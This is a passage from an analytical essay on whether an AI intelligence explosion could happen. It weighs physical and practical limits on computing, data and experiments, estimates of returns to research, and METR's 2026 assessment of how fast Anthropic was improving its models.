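| Bit erasures at Landauer's minimum | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 16-bit operations at the estimated limit of present chip technology | 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Operations enough to match a brain, by Carlsmith's best guess | 10<sup>15</sup> (plausibly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>) |
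| 16-bit operations at the efficiency of an H100 | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

A bit erasure and an arithmetic operation are different units, so dividing the first number by the third does not show that a brain could become seven million times as efficient. One operation on an ordinary chip passes through many gates, which may erase many bits, while a reversible computer could do the same arithmetic without erasing any. An H100 uses as much energy on one 16-bit operation as it would take to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

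In a long online debate, Jacob Cannell, a critic of Yudkowsky, argued that the brain is already near the thermodynamic limit on computation, so an AI could not quickly become vastly more efficient. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that his figures apply to one way of building a computer and are not limits set by physics. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit multiplication done in the brain's analogue style takes about 6,000 electronvolts, whereas physics allows a digital one to use less than 0.32. Moving a bit along a wire uses energy in practice, but a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

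Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build. On that reading, he may well be right that the brain is hard to beat per watt, since the best conventional chip in the table would be only about six times as efficient as Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. But this claim is much weaker than the one about thermodynamics, and it is also uncertain. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the brain's high energy costs suggest that evolution has optimised it heavily, but scientists are "basically clueless" about how its computation works.

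Efficiency per watt matters less for fast takeoff than it may seem, because an AI is not restricted to the brain's 20 watts. A gigawatt of H100s could perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. That is enough for 1.4 million brains by Carlsmith's best guess, or for one brain if a brain needs 10<sup>21</sup>. The largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The H100 figure is a peak speed, which memory and communication would reduce. Even so, the physics of computing does not appear to limit machine intelligence to anything near the human level.

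### Power, chips, data and experiments

Practical limits are nearer. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined electric power, chip production, data and latency (the delays as signals pass through a large system). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be feasible by 2030, if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That is 2,000 times the computation used to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the largest models of 2026 used about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, it is about 67 times as much as theirs, an increase that would take less than three years at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year.

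Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for chips still exceeded supply. But production can grow quickly. When Cannell made his argument, he noted that Nvidia made fewer than a million high-end GPUs a year. By late 2026, Broadcom was shipping about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Power may become the tighter limit around 2030. Epoch AI calculated that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, two million chips and $200 billion, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. For comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the company expected to reach the low double digits in 2027.

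Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as more typical for a cluster of that size. Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

Training text is also running short. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that developers will use up the available natural text this decade, and that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029. Matching the progress of about six years of past scaling would then take another 20 to 25 years. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that models need exponentially more data for steady gains. If developers have already used a tenth of all text, as its author guesses, using all of it would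 increase training data only tenfold.

Readers objected that people learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that better algorithms could let models do the same. The author replied that evolution may have already done much of the training for people. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI needs more text than exists. Models can also generate their own training data wherever a program can check the results. The shortage of text therefore matters most for skills that people rarely write about and programs can't check.

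| Limit | When it is likely to bind |
|---|---|
| Chip production | already, though supply is growing fast |
| Natural text | before about 2030 |
| Electric power for the largest sites | around 2030 |
| Construction of the largest data centres | already, with lead times of up to five years |
| Experiments | at any time, depending on the field |

Of the possible limits, the need for experiments is the hardest to put a date on. An AI can read every paper on a disease in a day, but it still has to wait for patients to respond to a drug. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that such testing is slow, often manual and unable to speed up overnight, and that simulations can't replace it because they contain only what their designers already knew. The argument is good for medicine but applies less to AI research, where most experiments run on computers, though large training runs still set a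 minimum time between generations of models.

Most of these limits slow the growth of computing power without removing the computers that already exist. A fast takeoff that began in 2028 could use the chips available then, and a power shortage two years later would come too late to prevent it. So whether these limits can stop a takeoff depends on how much progress AI researchers could make with a nearly fixed number of chips.

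### Faster and smarter

A different kind of ceiling would exist if there were a best possible way to think. The measure of intelligence that Hutter defined with Legg runs from 0 to 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the maximum score. No computer can run AIXI, but better machines can get closer to it. Hutter acknowledges that this upper bound would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible.

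He uses games to show why the matter is less simple. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, anyone who had learned a perfect strategy would be as intelligent as possible, and a machine a million times as fast would play no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no computer can do that in practice. Extra speed lets a chess player search further and play better, and there is plenty of room to improve before reaching the maximum.

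Greater speed can therefore sometimes increase intelligence. Hutter considers a thinker that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has more time to reflect on each observation, so it should decide better, but it gets less new information per hour of thought. An AI researcher that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would face this trade-off whenever it had to wait for a training run.

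We don't know where people stand on Hutter's scale. He doubts that they are close to the top and finds no good arguments that they are, but he can't rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs and dogs more intelligent than worms, and it would be a coincidence if the series ended with us. We agree, although extrapolating from three species is not strong evidence. Hutter also points out that a tiny lead near the maximum might decide who survives or holds power, so a small numerical gain could have large effects.

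He is more sceptical of an explosion if computing power stays fixed, and thinks it implausible even if algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this view, and recent growth in algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year, makes it look doubtful.

A limit on the quality of thought would not limit its speed or quantity. Even if no mind could reason better than the best human scientists, a million minds as good as theirs, running at a hundred times human speed, could do in days what would take every laboratory on Earth much longer, at least where they did not have to wait for experiments.

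### Alexander's theorem about designers

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander proposes a measure of intelligence by which a machine that fully understands a machine it creates must be more intelligent than that machine. If that were true of real AI systems, each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

Alexander's measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω<sup>2</sup> and far larger ones. A program can represent an ordinal by listing programs for smaller ones. Getting from one stage to the next requires noticing a pattern and generalising it, which is why Alexander thinks ordinals test intelligence.

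Imagine a machine alone in an empty room, with nothing to do but state mathematical facts forever. Its intelligence level is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a program. The theorem then goes roughly as follows:

1. Machine A designs machine B. A knows B's code and also knows that everything B asserts is true.
2. A can therefore write a program that lists every ordinal program B will ever recognise.
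3. Because B is truthful, all the programs on the list really represent ordinals, so A's new program represents an ordinal larger than any of them.
4. A knows this, so A has a higher intelligence level than B.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions are far from how people build AI. A has unlimited time to think, so it gets credit under Alexander's measure for anything it could work out by following B's code. By that standard, the programmers of a chess engine know every move it will make, because they could calculate the moves by hand if they lived long enough, yet they still lose to it. An intelligence explosion concerns what machines can do in hours or months, and Alexander's measure doesn't account for time.

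Step 1 also fails for language models. Their developers have the complete code and parameters, but they can't know that a model states only truths, because it sometimes states falsehoods. Alexander mentions that step 1 would also fail if two designers each wrote half of a new machine and kept it secret from the other, because neither would know the full code.

A weaker result doesn't depend on Alexander's definition of intelligence. It says that no infinite chain of machines can exist in which each one knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. Finite chains can still be of any length, because a descending sequence of ordinals that starts at ω can step first to a billion and then take a billion more steps. A fast takeoff might need only a dozen generations. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not "a foregone conclusion".

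### Chaos and hard problems

Some problems are too hard for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by only 20 days. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* concludes that even an AI a thousand times as smart as people would soon be limited by how unpredictable the world is.

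Other problems have definite answers that take too long to find. If the only way to find the best combination of yes-or-no choices is to try them all, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more choices. For some mathematical questions, no program can answer every case, however long it runs.

These limits are real, but they apply to people too. Yampolskiy points out that an AI does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. A good approximation is often nearly as useful as the perfect answer. An AI would have a large advantage if it could predict a company's sales or an enemy's plans even slightly further ahead than the best human experts can. Chaos limits that advantage most where experts already predict about as well as the available measurements allow.

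### Ord's list of ceilings

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which an intelligence explosion might stop. The right-hand column gives our assessment of where each one lies:

| Ceiling | What would stop the growth | Is it near human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | even an ideal reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaos | yes for simple games, probably not for most science |
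| Intelligence per unit of resources | the solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it is slow | no |
| The hardware paradigm | silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows | probably not, since developers can use more power |
| The algorithmic paradigm | even the best neural network may be a poor use of its computing power | unknown |
| Training data | too little data on knowledge that people don't put into words | possibly, for some skills |
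| The starting AI | its own weaknesses may stop the process early | unknown |

Ord adds that growth can stop because a system becomes too large or complicated to improve, long before it is close to perfect. This is a more plausible threat to a takeoff than the speed of light or Landauer's limit, and developers of large software projects know the problem well. This limit is also much harder to estimate than those physical limits, because nobody can calculate from first principles how complicated a neural network can become before its designers, human or artificial, can no longer improve it.

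The limits on data and algorithms deserve the most attention because they could in principle lie close to the human level. A model that learned only by imitating human text might struggle to become much more capable than the people who wrote it. Reinforcement learning removes this restriction on tasks where a program can check the answers.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics shows what can happen without that restriction. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture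 about the distribution of prime numbers.

The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The result proves a limit that no future AI can get around, however intelligent it is. Over ordinary numbers, the additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number derived from a square grid of numbers, grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

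Generations of excellent mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so the ceiling in mathematics is above the level of the best humans working alone or in ordinary teams. The proofs were not in the training data, which is strong evidence against any general argument that AI must stop at what people already know.

They are weaker evidence on whether a single AI reasons better than a great mathematician. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about 100 years of uninterrupted work. Human ideas may also have played a part. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. But for a takeoff, it matters little whether the advantage comes from better reasoning, greater speed or more agents, as long as it carries over to AI research.

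Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however. A program can check a proof line by line, no one has to wait for experiments, and the problem stays the same while the agents try thousands of approaches. Someone who designs a school system or runs a peace negotiation has none of these advantages. AI research lies somewhere in between, since a program can measure a model's error but can't easily judge which projects are worth running.

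### Slowing a takeoff and stopping superintelligence

A limit can prevent a fast takeoff without preventing superintelligence. Suppose AI could go from human level to superintelligence in one year if nothing delayed it, but power shortages and slow experiments make every step take ten times as long. The transition then takes ten years, too slow to count as a fast takeoff, but the resulting AI is just as capable. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a slowdown of this kind, in which the same growth takes more years.

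Only a ceiling below superintelligence would prevent both. Neither physics nor mathematics gives a good reason to expect such a ceiling, and the proofs of 2026 show that at least one demanding field has no ceiling at the human level. A shortage of data or a weakness of neural networks could still keep AI from far exceeding people at nearly all intellectual work, even if it far exceeded them at mathematics.

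A high ceiling does not imply a fast takeoff. Even if physics allows a machine a billion times as capable as any person, AI may still take a century to reach that level. People who predict an imminent explosion from Lloyd's enormous estimates of the physical limits of computation make the same mistake as those who rule one out because every exponential ends. Both infer the speed of progress from the existence of a limit.

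*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI will level off at the equivalent of an extremely intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows, and presents this limit as reassuring. But developers could copy such a mind a million times and run each copy faster than a human brain, and the result would probably count as superintelligence.

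## Estimates of how strong the feedback loop is

If a takeoff has to run on a nearly fixed number of chips, its speed depends largely on returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This number must exceed 1 for a fully automated loop to speed up. Researchers have tried to measure it for computer chips, AI software and the economy as a whole.

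### What Moore's law implies

The 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites against Bostrom comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They tested the assumption that a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. The assumption failed badly for chips, where each researcher's productivity has fallen 18-fold since 1971 (*Infinite Growth*, 2022).

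The same figures also give an estimate of about 5 for returns to research, because transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. Each doubling of transistor counts took only about 15% more research than the one before. A self-improvement loop could sustain itself even if each doubling took up to 100% more.

This calculation uses the number of researchers at work each year, but returns to research depend on cumulative effort. The two grow at the same rate only if effort has always grown steadily, and integrated circuits date only from about 1959. If we extend the growth in researchers back to that year and count nothing earlier, cumulative effort rose about 32-fold between 1971 and 2014, and estimated returns fall to about 4.2.

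It also attributes to researchers some progress that came from chip makers' spending on better factories and equipment. As an illustration, suppose capital mattered as much as researchers and grew 100-fold. Total effort would then have risen about 42-fold, and returns would be 3.9. If AI supplied only the research, the feedback loop would still need someone to pay for the factories.

Neither correction brings the figure close to 1. Davidson's estimates, which use cumulative research spending and the price of computing, are similar. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, puts them at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for GPUs from 2006 to 2022, and says both may be somewhat too high.

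Chips are an unusually favourable case, though. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. If economic productivity grows by 1.5% a year, it takes about 47 years to double, which implies returns of only about 0.3. The same study therefore implies returns far above the threshold for chips and far below it for the economy, and returns for AI software could lie anywhere in between.

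The reason productivity fell could also matter for AI. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) describes a dispute over whether problems have become harder or science has become worse at solving them, and considers the answer practically unimportant. But harder problems would slow any researcher, human or AI, while AIs might avoid some of the losses that come from the way people fund and organise science.

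### Estimates for AI software

To estimate returns for software, researchers compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort, usually measured by the number of people in the field. Eth and Davidson collected the following results, all from Epoch AI except the last:

| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
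| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding yes-or-no values that meet a set of conditions) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition row is the most relevant, and even its range extends below 1. According to Forethought, preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that returns for language models are at least as high.

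The last row is much weaker evidence. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4. But most programmers do not invent algorithms, and nearly half of the families had hardly improved, so a slightly different selection of families could have put the median close to zero.

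Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgement. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolding, multiply the gains from better training, which might double the estimate. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. That brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

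The difference between the two ends of that range is enormous. In the table, AI has just taken over all research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month:

| Returns to research | Each doubling takes | Gain in efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46-fold |
| 1 | equally long | 4,096-fold |
| 1.4 | 18% less time | infinite after 5.6 months, if the equation held |
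| 2 | 29% less time | infinite after 3.4 months, if the equation held |

These figures don't include duplicated effort or the time it takes to train new models. Today, algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year and training compute about fivefold, for a combined 30-fold gain. So without new chips, the first year after full automation would bring less progress than an ordinary year does now if returns are 0.5, and slightly more if they are 0.7. Eth and Davidson think a software explosion is at least decently likely under these conditions but say nobody can be confident either way.

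The data have serious weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress in language models that range from 1.5-fold a year (for pretraining at small scale) to tenfold a year. The training compute of models released since 2024 is uncertain. Staff counts for AI companies include people who do no research, and no company publishes how much it spends running AI for its own research.

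Counting only people as research input also overstates returns if experiments contributed to the progress. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues include both staff and chips, assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year, and estimate returns of about 1.

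Another uncertainty is what counts as software. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a comparison of training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Patel found that public datasets improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which is ordinary work for machine-learning researchers. This supports counting the gains as returns to AI research, at least for public data. The case would be weaker if the data had come from experts in other subjects, because AI researchers could not easily have produced it themselves.

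### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Better AI can also help design chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output finances more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

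A software loop that is too weak to cause an explosion on its own can still contribute to one. In a simplified version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues present, the strengths of the loops add up, and growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. For example, growth would not accelerate with a software loop of 0.6 alone, but it would if investment in computing and data added another 0.5.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and uses trends in AI progress to set the other numbers, so it does not measure returns. It also doesn't show whether AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, because this kind of growth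 is slow for most of the period and extremely fast at the end.

An earlier model by Davidson is easier to compare with calendar time. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, it gave a median of 2.9 years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Most of that period comes before AI reaches human level, so the estimate isn't a forecast of fast takeoff either.

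The economic loops are hard to calibrate because adding them to the software loop requires five more elasticities, and evidence on some of them is poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. AI companies' revenue has nonetheless grown about threefold a year, and it helps pay for chips. But chips and factories take time to build, so these loops matter more for a takeoff that lasts years than for one that lasts months.

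### Naam's estimate

In September 2026 Naam wrote that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which multiplies three quantities:

1. **Returns to research.** Cunningham and colleagues set this to 1, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last.
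2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Doubling efficiency should help a model about as much as doubling its training compute, which adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which one more index point raises research productivity. It is the least certain of the three.

The loop sustains itself if the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency at least double research productivity, which requires a productivity gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50%. The loop's strength is then about 0.6, and it would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

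Naam's range implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. We can reproduce his range with another method from the same paper, which multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI by the value of greater capability relative to more copies. According to older studies that Cunningham and colleagues use, one index point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If running AI takes 10% of research spending, a point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The 10% is our assumption, and Naam may have used different inputs.

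The index has been rising by 14 points a year. At the higher estimate of 9% per point, a year of AI progress makes research about 3.5 times as productive, while at the lower estimate of 1.5% to 3% per point, it makes research only 24% to 54% more productive.

The higher number is doubtful because it relies on people's own reports, and writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview put the gain at about fourfold. These are total gains from using AI, not gains per index point, so they don't settle whether the higher number is right.

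The lower numbers have weaknesses too. The 15% to 30% figure comes from separate studies of different tasks and older models. The spending share is also changing quickly, and doubling it doubles the calculated strength of the loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even if running AI takes a growing share of research spending, the loop might not become self-sustaining. If one point is worth 30% more copies, the loop becomes self-sustaining when that share reaches about half. If one point is worth only 15% more, the loop falls just short even when running AI takes the entire budget.

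Both estimates are also sensitive to returns to research, and so to how fast algorithms have improved. If research effort tripled each year, the model gives:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Needed per index point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.85 | 18% | 0.50 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.67 |
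| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.23 |

The first row is the average rate at which the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell from 2019 to 2026. The other rows are published estimates for language models. For someone who accepts the 9%, the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper brings the loop close to the threshold and the tenfold estimate takes it past, so the answer depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress they choose. The choice matters less with Naam's range, because even tenfold growth would leave the loop two to five times too weak.

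The calculation could also overstate returns. If running AI took up 5% of research spending and grew as fast as OpenAI's figure implies, research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year, not threefold, and returns would be lower throughout the table.

Robinson (2026) warns in *RSI Simulator*, a web game inspired by the paper, that such models depend heavily on their parameters. Naam himself says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed.

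A more basic objection is that the loop's strength may change after 2026. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI does more research per unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, so people limit research less as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop appears to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam's estimate is good evidence that no runaway was under way when he wrote, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that can do all the research.

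### Whether researchers can stand in for experiments

Even an AI that can do all the research needs chips for its experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, progress depends on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. Below 1, the scarcer input limits total output, and at 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

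The next table shows how much research effort would grow if compute stayed fixed and both inputs initially counted equally:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the real value. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, compute and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 yearly observations. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

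The estimate was 2.58 with compute measured in operations, and −0.10 with compute measured in experiments close to the size of the leading models. The model does not allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The first estimate implies that AI researchers could largely overcome a shortage of chips, and the second implies that they could hardly do so at all.

The reason is that the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' wages. An operation became much cheaper, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which usually happens when the cheaper input can easily replace the more expensive one. But leading models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on compute despite that increase suggests that the companies had no good substitute for large experiments.

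Neither result is robust. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently. The assumption weakens the −0.10 estimate most because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, when the data were supposed to show how many the companies chose to run.

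The higher estimate also has problems. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 falls below the threshold. They also point out that if operations were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

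The condition for an explosion depends on this elasticity. If it is above 1, the usual condition applies and returns to research must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, returns count only in proportion to labour's share, so if labour and compute each count for half, returns of 1.5 shrink to 0.75. If it is below 1, the loop can speed up without end only if new ideas become easier to find as research progresses. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

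Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a researcher might one day train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

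Whitfill and Wu's second version suggests why this may not be enough. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also make the leading models more capable for the same compute. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the leading ones, a given stock of chips can run no more tests than before. Learning from models a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-time gain. To keep the loop going, AI would have to get steadily better at extrapolating from small experiments.

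Some improvements may also appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If progress on a fixed stock of chips matched the small-scale rate, the same research effort would double efficiency less than half as often, and returns would fall by the same proportion.

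We find it hard to believe that the elasticity is 0, since that would mean a laboratory with careless researchers learns as much from its chips as one with excellent researchers. But a value somewhat below 1 seems quite possible. In that case, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers might speed up research several times over at first without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

### How much research better AI adds

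The largest disagreement is over how much a doubling of AI efficiency adds to useful research effort:

| Calculation | Research effort added by doubling AI efficiency |
|---|---|
| Forethought, after full automation | 100% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, since coding agents appeared | about 50% |
| Naam's range, with returns to research of 1 | 7% to 15% |
| Elasticity of 0, with a fixed number of chips | 0% |

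These figures describe different situations, so they don't all contradict one another. People still did much of the research in 2026, which could explain why the effect was then well below 100%. Forethought's 100% depends on nothing else becoming the bottleneck once people are no longer needed. (Eth and Davidson allow for scarce chips separately, by lowering their estimate of returns.) If experiments become the bottleneck, the loop could be too weak to sustain itself even after the rest of the work is automated.

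AI companies could test how much labour and computing power each contribute to research progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of both. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both doubled. If doubling the researchers alone produced nearly as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of chips would do little to prevent a fast takeoff.

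## Whether AI development was speeding up in 2026

Outsiders can't run the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. But in the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and that review produced probably the best public evidence so far on whether AI was speeding up AI research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded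 by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies let it use their models for free.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where the instructions are clear and someone can grade the result. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

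| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised the team |

At 1.9 times the old speed, one year brings almost two years' worth of earlier progress. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the wider range to different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. So a speedup of only 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, is a serious possibility.

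METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. If we take both central figures literally, the speed rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI supplied 80% of the increase, so AI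 alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

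Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for fast takeoff, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. It's also a fairly weak claim, since a bottleneck may not be obvious until researchers run into it. METR adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

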